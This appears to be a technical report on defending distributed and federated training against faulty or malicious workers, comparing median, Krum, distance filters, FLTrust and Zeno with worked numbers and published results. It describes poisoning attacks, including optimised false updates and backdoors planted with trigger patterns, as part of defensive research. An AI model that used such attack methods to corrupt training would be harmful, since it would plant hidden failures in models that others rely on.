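# Weighting the reports of possibly faulty workers by their deviation from a trusted reference

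## Why a server needs a way to discount faulty reports

Distributed machine learning trains one model on many computers at once. A central computer, the server, holds the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The other computers, the workers, each hold some of the training data. In every round, the server sends out the current parameters, each worker uses its own data to compute how they should change, and the server averages the proposed changes and applies the result. If some workers are broken or hostile, the average can be badly wrong. Whoever runs the server then needs a way to decide which proposed changes to trust less. One way is to compare them with a vector that the server has computed itself from a little data known to be clean.

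People sometimes spread training across machines because a large model needs more computation than one machine can supply, and sometimes because the data cannot be moved. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning, in which the data stays on people's phones and the server combines only the updates that the phones compute. According to *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), published by the EDPS, the European Union's data protection authority, keeping raw data at its source lowers the risk to privacy. In October 2026, Google Research announced a new federated learning system that shifts computation to the server, in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

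The groups of workers vary widely. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, studied federations of four and six medical centres. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with a suitable graphics card could join. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters, and the organisers counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

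### One round of training, in numbers

Suppose three workers have each measured a quantity, and the model is a single number w that estimates it. For a worker whose measurement is c, let the loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data, be ½(w − c)². The gradient is the slope of the loss, which here is w − c. If w is currently 3 and the workers measured 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, their gradients are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with an average of 1.0. A positive gradient means that the loss rises as w rises, so the server lowers w by the average gradient times a small number called the step size. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 3 to 2.9. The loss for the middle worker falls from 0.5 to 0.405, and further rounds bring w closer to 2.

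In a real model, the gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, possibly billions in total. Federated workers often take several training steps on their own data, then send either their new parameters or an update, which is the new parameters minus the old. An update already points toward lower loss, so the server adds it. Below, a report is any vector a worker sends, and an aggregation rule is the formula that combines a round's reports into one vector.

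This report often uses two measures to compare vectors. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them and does not depend on their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Vectors at the same Euclidean distance from a reference can have different cosine similarities to it. For example, (6, 8) and (3, −1) are both at distance 5 from (3, 4), but their cosine similarities to it are 1 and about 0.32.

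### How one worker can set the average

Now a fourth worker joins, and its operator wants the average to be −5. Four reports with that average must sum to −20. The honest reports sum to 3, so the fourth worker sends −23. The server computes 3 − 0.1 × (−5) = 3.5, which moves the model away from the truth. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) gives the general formula. If there are M workers, the honest gradients sum to g and the attacker wants the average to be g′, the faulty worker sends Mg′ − g.

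Unequal weights do not help if the server fixes them in advance. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that under any fixed, non-zero weights, a single faulty worker can make the result equal any vector. The worker subtracts the others' weighted contributions from the vector it wants, divides by its own weight, and reports the result. They add that the server could prevent this by setting that worker's weight to zero, but only if it could detect which worker is faulty, which would make the weights depend on the reports.

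Faulty reports can do damage even when they are harder to notice than a −23 among reports near 1. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) split a set of handwritten digits among 40 machines and changed every label on two of them, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. Those two machines computed their gradients correctly from the wrong labels and sent values of moderate size. The accuracy of the averaged model fell from 88.0% to 76.8%.

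Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything. The name comes from a 1982 problem about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger whether to attack a city. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) assumes that the faulty workers have access to all the data, every program in the system and even the server's random numbers. They can collude, and different workers may be faulty in different rounds. The defender can rely on an honest server and an upper limit on the number of faulty workers, usually written f.

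Accidental faults are mostly milder than the worst case. Some are easy to notice because they interrupt training. Avraham and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from faults in processors or memory. Silent data corruptions are harder to notice because the hardware returns a wrong result without raising an error. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the wrong value can pass into the parameters while the loss looks normal. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that such faults can resemble harmless noise but can also make the loss jump or push the parameters permanently off course. However, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that on defective machines from a production fleet, the errors within a single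 step were small compared with the true gradient. The worst-case model is still useful because a rule that withstands the worst case also withstands milder faults, and because nobody has vetted the workers in a network that anyone can join.

### Three rules that rely on a majority

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the workers' values for each parameter and takes the middle one. For 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and −23, the two middle values are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is their average, 0.95. It would still be 0.95 if the faulty worker had sent −23 million. If more than half of the values lie in an interval, the median does too, so an honest majority keeps it within the range of the honest values. Once half the values are faulty, the median can fall outside that range. In the experiment with relabelled digits, the median brought accuracy back to 87.2%.

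The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. The server drops the k largest and the k smallest values and averages the rest. With k = 1, it drops −23 and 1.1 in the example, and the remaining values again average 0.95. The faulty values may all be among the largest or all among the smallest, so k must be at least the number of faulty workers. It must also be less than half the number of all workers, or there is nothing left to average. Together these conditions require an honest majority. Yin and colleagues got 86.9% accuracy with this rule. Their error bounds favour it over the median when each worker holds little data, but unlike the median, it needs someone to supply an upper limit on the share of faulty workers.

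Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole vectors. With n workers, of which at most f are faulty, the server adds up each report's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the report with the smallest total. Suppose the reports are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −23, with f = 1, so that each total covers two neighbours. The report 1.0 has the smallest total, 0.02, while −23 has more than 1,100, so the server uses 1.0. Krum leaves distant reports out of the sum because two colluders could defeat a rule that included them. Suppose the honest reports are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and one colluder sends −99 while the other sends −24, which is the average of all five. If the server summed the squared distances to all the other reports, the total would be about 7,500 for −24 and about 10,600 for the best honest report, which is much farther from −99, so the server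 would pick −24.

The proof for Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, slightly more than an honest majority. Malkani points out that, under this condition, a federation of four hospitals cannot use Krum against even one faulty member. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages the several reports with the lowest totals. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

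They also state a limit that no rule of this kind can beat. It applies to the squared distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest reports, divided by the variance of those reports. This ratio is bounded only if n exceeds 2f, and even then its worst-case value is at least f/(n − 2f). With 100 workers, this minimum is 0.125 when ten are faulty, 2 when forty are, and 24.5 when forty-nine are, so the protection can weaken considerably even while most workers are honest.

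### When half the reports are false

Suppose six workers report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1, and either the three positive reports or the three negative ones are honest. The median and the trimmed mean are both 0, which leaves the model unchanged. The right answer is either 1 or −1, but the server receives the same six numbers in both cases, so it must compute the same output. Any output is at least 1 away from one of the two answers, so no formula can guarantee a smaller error. The attacker also chooses how far apart the two clusters of reports lie, so the possible error has no limit. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same point about data in general. If half the data is a shifted copy of the other half, no one can tell from the data alone which half is real. When more than half the workers are faulty, the attacker has a further advantage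 because the false cluster can be the larger one.

Faulty workers can realistically make up half of a small federation. Among four hospitals it takes only two, and Malkani finds no valid robust rule for that case. One faulty worker can be enough when the server weights reports by the amount of data behind them, as servers often do. In one of Malkani's federations, which classifies skin lesions, one centre of six holds 53.4% of the training images, so a weighted median follows that centre alone, even when everyone is honest. When Malkani made the centre hostile, the rules that depended on the weights lost between 16 and 25 percentage points of accuracy to the attack itself, in addition to the effect of losing the centre's honest data. In open networks, an attacker may not need to corrupt any existing workers, because it can add fake ones. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) allows for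 fake workers and traces the weakness of the older rules to the lack of a "root of trust", without which any worker might be malicious as far as the server can tell.

### A reference from outside

To break the tie, the server needs information that did not come from the workers. Suppose it has one reliable measurement of its own, 2.05, which gives a gradient of 0.95 at w = 3. The positive reports all lie within 0.15 of this gradient, while the negative ones are almost 2 away. The server can therefore trust the positive reports, and could do so even if they were only three out of fifty.

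The vector 0.95 is the reference vector, written g0, and the data used to compute it is the trusted data. Charikar and colleagues began a statistical theory of how to use a few verified points to pick the right answer from a short list when most of the data is false, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) develops it further. In training, weighting reports by their deviation from g0 depends on whether honest reports lie closer to g0 than faulty ones.

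In each round, the server scores every report by its agreement with the reference. It may then discard reports whose scores are too low, or down-weight them by multiplying each report by its score, adding up the results and dividing by the sum of the scores. Discarding removes a faulty report completely, but also loses an honest report that falls just short of the threshold. Down-weighting keeps part of both, so a faulty worker can still shift the average by sending a larger report. If the three honest reports each score 1 and the faulty report of −23 scores 0.01, the weighted average is 0.92, close to the honest average of 1. If the faulty worker sends −2,300 and still scores 0.01, the average drops to about −6.6. A low positive score therefore offers little protection unless the server also limits the length of reports, or the score shrinks faster than the report grows.

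A reputation is a number that the server keeps for each worker and updates from that worker's scores over many rounds, which reduces the effect of chance in any single round. Using it assumes that a worker's past scores help predict how reliable its next report will be. The fault model of Chen and colleagues does not make this assumption, because it allows the set of faulty workers to change every round.

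Real systems combine these methods. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 72-billion-parameter language model by participants nobody had approved in advance. A validator, which judges reports in the server's place, measures the loss on small batches of data before and after applying a participant's report. The difference is the participant's score for that round. Because the validator tests only some participants each round, and on little data, it also keeps a ranking of participants across rounds, which serves as their reputation. It uses the scores, the ranking and some quick checks to select each round's contributors. The system then rescales the selected reports relative to their median length so that no single one dominates.

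Researchers disagree about where the reference should come from and what counts as agreeing with it. Some compare each report with a trusted gradient, by distance or by angle, and give closer reports more weight. Others test whether applying the report reduces the loss on the trusted data. A third group considers one round too noisy to judge a worker by, and bases the worker's weight on its reputation over many rounds. The rest use no trusted dataset and take the reference from a leader or from the participants' own reports, so the problem of the two clusters arises again.

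## Scoring reports by distance or angle from a trusted gradient

The most direct way to use trusted data is for the server to compute its own gradient, g0, in every round and compare each report with it. On one view, this comparison is enough to judge any number of workers. Enough colluding workers can make a false report look typical under the median or Krum, but here a report's score depends only on that report and g0, so other workers can't affect it. The server doesn't need to estimate how many workers are faulty. It also keeps no records, so the set of faulty workers can change every round, and new workers are treated the same as old ones.

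### Accepting only reports near the trusted gradient

In *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2019), Cao and Lai turned this idea into a filter. Before training starts, the server picks a small set of clean data points, S0, at random and keeps it for the whole run. In each round it computes the gradient g0 on S0 and accepts a report g only if

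‖g − g0‖ ≤ ξ‖g0‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and ξ is a constant that the operator chooses in advance. The server then averages the accepted reports and g0, weighting each by the amount of data used to compute it.

The accepted reports all lie in a ball of radius ξ‖g0‖ around g0. Any weighted average of them also lies in that ball, so the result is within ξ‖g0‖ of g0 even if every accepted report is false. With ξ = 0.25, a thousand hostile workers can move the server's step away from g0 by at most a quarter of g0's length. This bound is the main argument for using trusted data. The argument doesn't depend on how many workers are honest, but it does require g0 to be a fair estimate of the true gradient.

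In the one-number example from the previous section, w is 3, the trusted measurement of 2.05 gives a g0 of 0.95, and ξ = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.24. The honest reports of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 pass, while −23 fails. A faulty worker can still pass, but only with a number between 0.71 and 1.19, and any such number moves w toward the true value.

A smaller ξ leaves attackers less room but makes the server reject more honest reports. If ξ is below 1, it also limits the angle between an accepted report and g0. In *Robust Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2018), an earlier version of the work, Cao and Lai had only 50 trusted data points and used ξ = 0.975. With that value, the server can accept some reports up to 77 degrees away from g0 and others almost twice as long as g0. In the 2019 simulations they had 1,000 trusted points and used ξ = 0.267, which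 limits the angle to about 15 degrees and the length to between 0.73 and 1.27 times that of g0.

Cao and Lai recommend setting the threshold ξ to a constant times |S0|^(−1/4), where |S0| is the number of trusted points. The random error in an average of |S0| points shrinks faster, in proportion to |S0|^(−1/2). With 16 times as much trusted data, the error in g0 falls to a quarter while ξ halves. Each worker holds at least as much data as the server, so its error is no larger. More trusted data therefore makes honest reports more likely to pass and reduces how far an attacker's report can deviate from g0 and still pass.

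With little trusted data, the filter can reject honest reports late in training. The radius is proportional to the length of g0, which shrinks as the model approaches the best fit for the trusted data, but the differences between honest reports do not shrink. In the example, the honest gradients always differ from g0 by 0.05 or 0.15. Once w falls below 2.25, the radius is less than 0.05, so the server rejects every honest report. It then follows its own gradient to 2.05, although the workers' measurements would have taken it to 2.0.

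Cao and Lai first tested the filter on a simulated regression problem with 20 parameters and 100 workers. In one attack, each hostile worker sent the negative of its correctly computed gradient. Both the filter and the median-based rule of Chen and colleagues converged with 48 such workers, but only the filter converged with 90. The filter catches this attack easily because the distance between a negated gradient and g0 is about twice the length of g0, more than seven times what ξ = 0.267 permits. Hostile workers that sent random vectors did a little better, since some of the vectors passed.

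They also trained models to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and cars from planes, with 50 workers and 200 trusted images. When 30 of the workers were hostile, Krum and the median-based rule failed, but the filter kept its accuracy. The attackers did not choose their reports with the filter in mind in either set of tests.

A second version of the filter uses an upper limit p on the number of faulty workers. Of the reports that pass the basic test, the server keeps only the closest to the trusted gradient, up to the total number of workers minus p. Cao and Lai compared the two versions with 60 hostile workers out of 100 and p set to 75. The limit helped when the hostile workers sent random vectors, but made the results worse when they sent negated gradients. In that case the basic test had already rejected all 60 false reports, so keeping only the 25 closest of those that passed discarded good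 ones.

### Separating direction from length

A distance test treats an error in direction and a difference in length as the same kind of fault. A report of 2g0 points the same way as g0, but it lies ‖g0‖ away, so a server with ξ below 1 rejects it. In federated learning, honest updates can easily differ in length, for example because some workers take more training steps than others.

FLTrust handles direction and length separately. (Its first author, Xiaoyu Cao, is not the Cao of Cao and Lai.) One round works as follows:

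1. The server sends out the parameters w. Each worker trains on its own data and reports its update, gi. The server runs the same training procedure on the trusted data to get its own update, g0.
2. The server computes the cosine similarity ci between each gi and g0.
3. It sets each worker's score to ci if that is positive and to 0 otherwise. Machine learning researchers call this clipping operation ReLU.
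4. It rescales every report to the length of g0, by multiplying gi by ‖g0‖/‖gi‖.
5. It multiplies each rescaled report by its score, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the scores. It then adds this aggregate, times a step size, to w.

An example needs at least two parameters. With only one, every report with the same sign as g0 would score 1 and be rescaled to the length of g0, so the aggregate would always equal g0. Suppose g0 is (1, 0) and four workers send the reports in the first column.

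| Report | Cosine with g0 | Score | Rescaled report | Score × rescaled report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.894 | 0.894 | (0.894, 0.447) | (0.80, 0.40) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.36, −0.48) |
| (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 50) | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The last column adds up to (1.16, −0.08). Dividing by the sum of the scores, 1.494, gives an aggregate of about (0.78, −0.05), which is close to g0. The plain mean of the four reports is (−1.85, 12.55).

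Distance and angle can rank the same reports differently. Here (2, 1) has a higher cosine with g0 than (0.6, −0.8) does, but it is farther from g0, at a distance of 1.41 compared with 0.89. With ξ = 0.975, Cao and Lai's filter would accept (0.6, −0.8) and reject (2, 1). With ξ = 0.267, it would reject all four reports and use g0 alone.

The server rescales every report to length ‖g0‖, so a faulty worker can't make up for a low score by sending a longer report, and the aggregate can never be longer than g0. The aggregate's component along g0 is ‖g0‖ times the sum of the squared scores divided by the sum of the scores. In the example that is (0.8 + 0.36)/1.494, or 0.78. This component is positive whenever any report has a positive score, so each such step goes at least partly in the trusted direction, however many workers are faulty.

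That guarantee is weaker than the distance filter's. If every worker sent (0.1, 0.995), the aggregate would be that same vector, which is almost at a right angle to g0. But the server can use honest reports that are far from g0 because of the workers' data, and it has no threshold to tune.

Rescaling also lengthens short reports. Cao and colleagues argue that short reports are more likely to come from honest workers, so lengthening them dilutes the false ones. The formula does not include the amount of data behind a report. A medical centre with more than half of a federation's images, like the one in Malkani's study, would have the same weight as any other centre with the same score. This prevents such a centre from dominating the result, but also means that its extra data adds no weight to its report.

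The trusted dataset can be small enough to make by hand. Cao and colleagues suggest that a company could hire people to label some digits, and mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create clean data for next-word prediction. In each round, the server does one extra training run on this dataset and computes one cosine per worker, whereas Krum requires the distance between every pair of reports.

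### Error rates under attack

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets: handwritten digits divided among the workers in two ways, pictures of clothing, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients, and readings from smartphone sensors. They used 100 workers for most datasets, 40 for the tissue images and 30 for the sensor data, where each worker was one real phone user. In each case, 20% of the workers were malicious and the server had 100 trusted examples. For most datasets, about half the examples of each class went to a single group of workers, so honest workers had noticeably different data. The researchers used the exact number of malicious workers to set up Krum and the trimmed mean, but not FLTrust.

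The attacks came from earlier work. In the simplest, malicious workers train on wrong labels. In the Krum and Trim attacks, they use optimisation to choose false reports that push the aggregate as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have taken. The Krum attack targets Krum, and the Trim attack targets the trimmed mean and the median. The scaling attack plants a backdoor, so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a certain pattern, the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. Each malicious worker adds examples with the trigger to its data, trains on them, and multiplies its update by the number of workers so that averaging does not dilute it.

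The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each model misclassified. With ten classes, random guessing would give 0.90. The last row gives the share of images containing the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Wrong labels | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
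| Krum attack | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Trim attack | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Scaling attack, error | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Scaling attack, trigger success | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The older rules increase error even when every worker is honest. Krum's error of 0.54 is more than three times that of plain averaging, while FLTrust's is within 0.02 of plain averaging. The median needs only a majority of honest workers, yet the Trim attack ruined it with just 20% of workers malicious. When honest reports differ a lot, an attacker can choose from many false reports that stay within their range, and the trusted gradient rules out many of these.

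On all six datasets, FLTrust's error under attacks that aimed to raise it was at most 0.04 higher than the error of plain averaging without an attack. These attacks included one designed against FLTrust.

FLTrust's advantage was sometimes small. On the evenly divided digits, wrong labels raised the error of plain averaging only from 0.04 to 0.06, so a defence had little error to remove. On the tissue images, the median did slightly better than FLTrust against the scaling attack, with an error of 0.11 against 0.14. The Trim attack produced the clearest differences. On the tissue images, it raised the error of plain averaging to 0.64 and that of the median to 0.44, while FLTrust's error stayed at 0.13.

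On the unevenly divided digits, Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust's error stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack until 90% of the workers were malicious. For the attack designed against FLTrust, they put the limit at roughly 40% to 60%, depending on the dataset. Under the Krum attack, the median and the trimmed mean already had errors above 0.85 when 40% of the workers were malicious. Increasing the trusted data from 100 examples to 500 lowered FLTrust's errors only slightly. The trusted examples in these tests came from the same distribution as the workers' data, and the results got worse when the researchers skewed that sample heavily toward one class.

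### Removing the parts one at a time

Cao and colleagues also ran FLTrust on the unevenly divided digits with individual parts removed or changed. The full rule had an error of 0.05 or 0.06 in every case.

Without clipping, negative cosines become negative scores, and the error was 0.28 with no attack and at least 0.90 under every attack. The worked example suggests why. If (−10, 0) keeps its score of −1, its contribution is −1 times (−1, 0), or (1, 0), which points the right way. But the sum of the scores falls from 1.494 to 0.494, and dividing by it gives an aggregate of (4.37, −0.16), more than four times as long as g0. With a second report of (−10, 0), the sum becomes negative and the aggregate is (−6.25, 0.16), which points almost exactly the wrong way. Honest workers with unusual data can also have negative cosines, which would explain the poor result without an attack.

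Without rescaling, the error stayed at 0.08 or below under most attacks, but the scaling attack raised it to 0.94. The trigger worked on only 8% of the images that contained it, so the attack had ruined the model's accuracy instead of planting a backdoor. Rescaling therefore protects mainly against very long reports. When the server shortened long reports but left short ones alone, the error was 0.06 throughout, so enlarging short reports made almost no difference in this test.

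The last change was to include g0 in the average with a score of 1, much as Cao and Lai's filter does. This raised the error to 0.07 without an attack, to at most 0.10 under the older attacks, and to 0.94 under the attack designed against FLTrust. Cao and colleagues explain that g0 comes from a small dataset, and that giving it a full score reduces the influence of honest workers. This accounts well for the small increases but less convincingly for the 0.94, because a model trained on the trusted data alone had an error of 0.21.

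### A fine-tuning test in 2026

The original experiments mostly trained small models from scratch. Many developers now start from a pretrained model and use the workers only to adapt it. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested FLTrust in that setting. They took an image model with about 970,000 parameters and fine-tuned it centrally to recognise sketches of ten kinds of object, reaching 97.5% accuracy. Ten workers with differing data then spent 50 rounds adjusting only the final layer, which has 12,810 parameters. The server kept 1,000 images from the central stage as trusted data. Developers who have already fine-tuned a model will usually have such data, which largely removes FLTrust's main drawback, the need to collect it.

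Malicious workers planted a backdoor by adding a small white pattern to 20% of their training images and labelling those images as donuts. They trained normally and did not scale up their updates. The table gives the percentage of other sketches that the final model classified as donuts once the pattern was added.

| Malicious workers | Plain averaging | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
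| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% |

Accuracy on normal sketches hardly changed under either rule, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed the backdoor. In a separate attack, three workers labelled their circles as donuts. The final model classified 12.6% of circles as donuts under plain averaging and 0.8% under FLTrust. Computing the trusted update made the runs take about 6% longer.

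FLTrust gave honest workers average scores between 0.38 and 0.43, and malicious workers average scores between 0.16 and 0.29. No worker scored zero in any round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. Most of a malicious worker's data was clean, so most of its update agreed with g0. With five backdoor workers, the malicious share of the total weight fell from 50.1% to 26.6%, a much smaller reduction than the fall in the backdoor's success. Perifanis and Pavlidis infer that rescaling also helped reduce the backdoor's success.

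A low score slows a backdoor of this kind but does not stop it. With five malicious workers, the backdoor's success rate under FLTrust was still rising when the experiment ended, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50. When all ten workers were malicious, the server could only redistribute weight among poisoned updates, and the rule gave almost no protection. The distance filter would have a similar problem, since a mostly honest update also lies fairly close to g0.

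Results may be weaker elsewhere. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once, and their attackers did not adapt to the rule. The trusted images also came from the same source as the test images, which favours the defence. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), an evaluation of defences for systems that detect network intrusions, criticises that field for relying on single runs and on trusted data that overlaps with the workers' data. Only the criticism about single runs applies to the sketch experiment, because Perifanis and Pavlidis kept the trusted images separate from the workers' images, as Cao and colleagues had done.

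### Does the angle still work in large models?

Later designs often keep the trusted dataset but change how the server uses it. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026), for example, computes a reference direction from trusted data, as FLTrust does, but modifies each report before averaging.

Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *H+*, argue that the cosine tends toward zero when vectors have very many entries, so the server may fail to recognise honest workers in a large model. In their method, the server instead compares short random segments of each report with the same segments of the reference. It repeats this several times and keeps only the workers that rank among the most similar every time.

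The argument is correct for unrelated vectors, since two random vectors with 12,810 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.009 in magnitude. But honest reports are related to g0 because they estimate similar gradients. In the sketch experiment, which had exactly that many parameters, honest scores were more than 40 times as large. High dimension can even help the server, since it pushes the scores of random reports toward zero. Low scores alone don't affect the weights either, because the server divides each score by the sum of the scores, so halving every score leaves the weights unchanged.

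Low scores shorten the steps. If all the cosines are about 0.1, the aggregate moves only a tenth as far along g0 as the server's own update would. Honest workers' scores can fall that low when each worker computes its gradient from a few examples and random error makes up most of the report. The error of most existing robust methods grows with the number of parameters, a related problem that Liu, Huang and colleagues raise in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*.

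FLTrust did badly in experiments by Zuo and colleagues, which used 50 workers, 50% to 90% of them faulty, and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. FLTrust reached an accuracy of 23% to 32%, depending on the attack, while H+ reached 41% to 54%. H+ had the advantage of receiving the number of honest workers as an input, but it stayed well ahead when the researchers set that number too low.

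FLTrust's results suggest that the faulty workers were not its main problem. When they sent random noise, its accuracy was 32% with half the workers faulty and 30% with nine-tenths faulty. Accuracy should have fallen much more if FLTrust had been letting false reports through. Slow learning would explain the results better, because Zuo and colleagues trained for only 100 rounds, whereas Cao and colleagues trained for between 1,000 and 2,500. It is hard to be sure without a run in which all workers were honest. The comparison also doesn't show whether distance would have done better than angle, since Zuo and colleagues omitted Cao and Lai's filter, which they considered relatively obsolete and for which they had no public code.

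## Scoring reports by whether they reduce the loss on trusted data

A report close to the trusted gradient can make the model worse while a more distant one improves it. Some researchers therefore regard distance and angle as proxies for a report's effect on the model. The server can measure that effect directly by taking a trial step with each report and scoring the report by how much the step reduces the loss on the trusted data.

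Suppose a model has two parameters and its loss on the trusted data is ½(w₁² + 10w₂²), which is much steeper in w₂ than in w₁. At w = (4, 0.4), this trusted loss is 8.8 and the trusted gradient g0 is (4, 4). The step size is 0.2, and two workers send these reports:

| Report | Distance from g0 | Cosine with g0 | Parameters after the step | Trusted loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 7) | 3 | 0.965 | (3.2, −1) | 10.12 |
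| B = (8, 4) | 4 | 0.949 | (2.4, −0.4) | 3.68 |

A is closer to g0 than B in both distance and angle, and Cao and Lai's filter with ξ = 0.6 would accept A and reject B. But A raises the loss by 1.32, while B lowers it by 5.12. A differs from g0 in the steep direction, where the step overshoots the minimum. B differs in the gentle direction, where a longer step helps. Whether A lowers the loss also depends on the step size. With a step of 0.01, both reports lower the loss, A by 0.41 and B by 0.47.

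### Trying every report and dropping the worst

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, score a report g by

f(w) − f(w − γg) − ρ‖g‖²,

where f is the average loss on a few trusted examples, γ is the step size and ρ is a small positive constant. The server drops the b reports with the lowest scores and averages the rest. The operator must set b to at least the number of faulty workers. The server picks new trusted examples in every round, after the reports have arrived, so that no worker can tailor its report to them.

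The last term of the score penalises long reports. In the earlier one-number example, w was 3, the trusted measurement was 2.05 and the step size was 0.1. An honest report of 1.0 moves w to 2.9, which is 0.85 above the trusted measurement. A report of 18 moves w to 1.2, which is 0.85 below it, so both reports lower the trusted loss by 0.09. Any report between 0 and 19 lowers this loss, whereas the distance filter with ξ = 0.25 accepted only reports between 0.71 and 1.19. With ρ = 0.0005, the value in Xie and colleagues' experiments, the honest report scores about 0.09 and the report of 18 scores −0.07.

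A false report can survive the cut only if it scores well. Suppose 12 of 20 workers are faulty and the server drops the 12 lowest-scoring reports. The best of all 20 reports scores at least as high as the best honest one, the second best at least as high as the second-best honest one, and so on down to the eighth, which is the last one kept. The argument holds even with only one honest worker, but the server must still set b at least as high as the number of faulty workers.

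Setting b too high also increases the error bound, because the server then discards honest reports. The bound includes the term (b − q + 1)(m − q)V/(m − b)², where V is the variance of the honest gradients, m the number of workers and q the number of faulty ones. With 20 workers, 8 of them faulty, this term is V/12 for b = 8, about 0.94V for b = 12 and 6.75V for b = 16.

The server computes the trusted loss once before the trial steps and once after each of them. With 20 workers and four trusted images, that makes 84 evaluations per round. Xie and colleagues compare this with the 190 distances that Krum needs, assuming that an evaluation takes about as much computation as one pass through the parameters. This understates Zeno's computation, since image networks typically use each parameter many times per image. But each worker computed gradients on 100 images per round, so the server still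 did less work than one worker.

Zeno was tested on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, 8 or 12 of them faulty. In one test, the faulty workers all sent the same reversed gradient. With 12 faulty workers, only Zeno kept training from failing catastrophically. With 8, even plain averaging did well, because the reversed gradients were no larger in magnitude than the honest ones and the honest majority outweighed them.

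### Replacing the trial step with an inner product

In asynchronous training, the server updates the model as soon as any worker responds. It then has no group of reports to rank, and a trial step for every arrival would be slow. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, designed a cheaper test for this setting, with a fixed threshold. It relies on the first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight slope over a short step:

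f(w − γg) ≈ f(w) − γ(g0 · g).

Here g0 · g is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Rearranging gives

f(w) − f(w − γg) ≈ γ(g0 · g).

The server can therefore estimate the fall in loss from the trusted gradient and one inner product per report.

The approximation ignores curvature, which is why A failed in the two-parameter example. It predicts that the loss will fall by 8.8 for A and 9.6 for B, but the loss actually rises by 1.32 for A and falls by 5.12 for B. With a step size of 0.01, it predicts falls of 0.44 and 0.48, close to the true falls of 0.41 and 0.47.

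In Zeno++ the server also rescales each report to the length of g0, as FLTrust later did. The inner product then equals ‖g0‖² times the cosine c. The server accepts a report if γ(g0 · g) − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε, where ε is a tolerance set by the operator. Dividing by γ‖g0‖² turns this into

c ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖g0‖².

The loss test is now an angle test, and it again ranks A above B. With the values used in the experiments (ρ = 0.002, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1), the threshold is about 0.02 when g0 is long and −0.08 when its length is 1. When the length is below about 0.31, the server accepts every report, even one that points directly away from g0. Rescaling limits the harm by keeping those steps short.

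The server recomputes g0 from 128 examples after every ten updates, which averages 12.8 gradients per update, a tenth of what a worker computes for one report. Between recomputations, g0 is slightly out of date, and the error bound grows with the square of the permitted delay.

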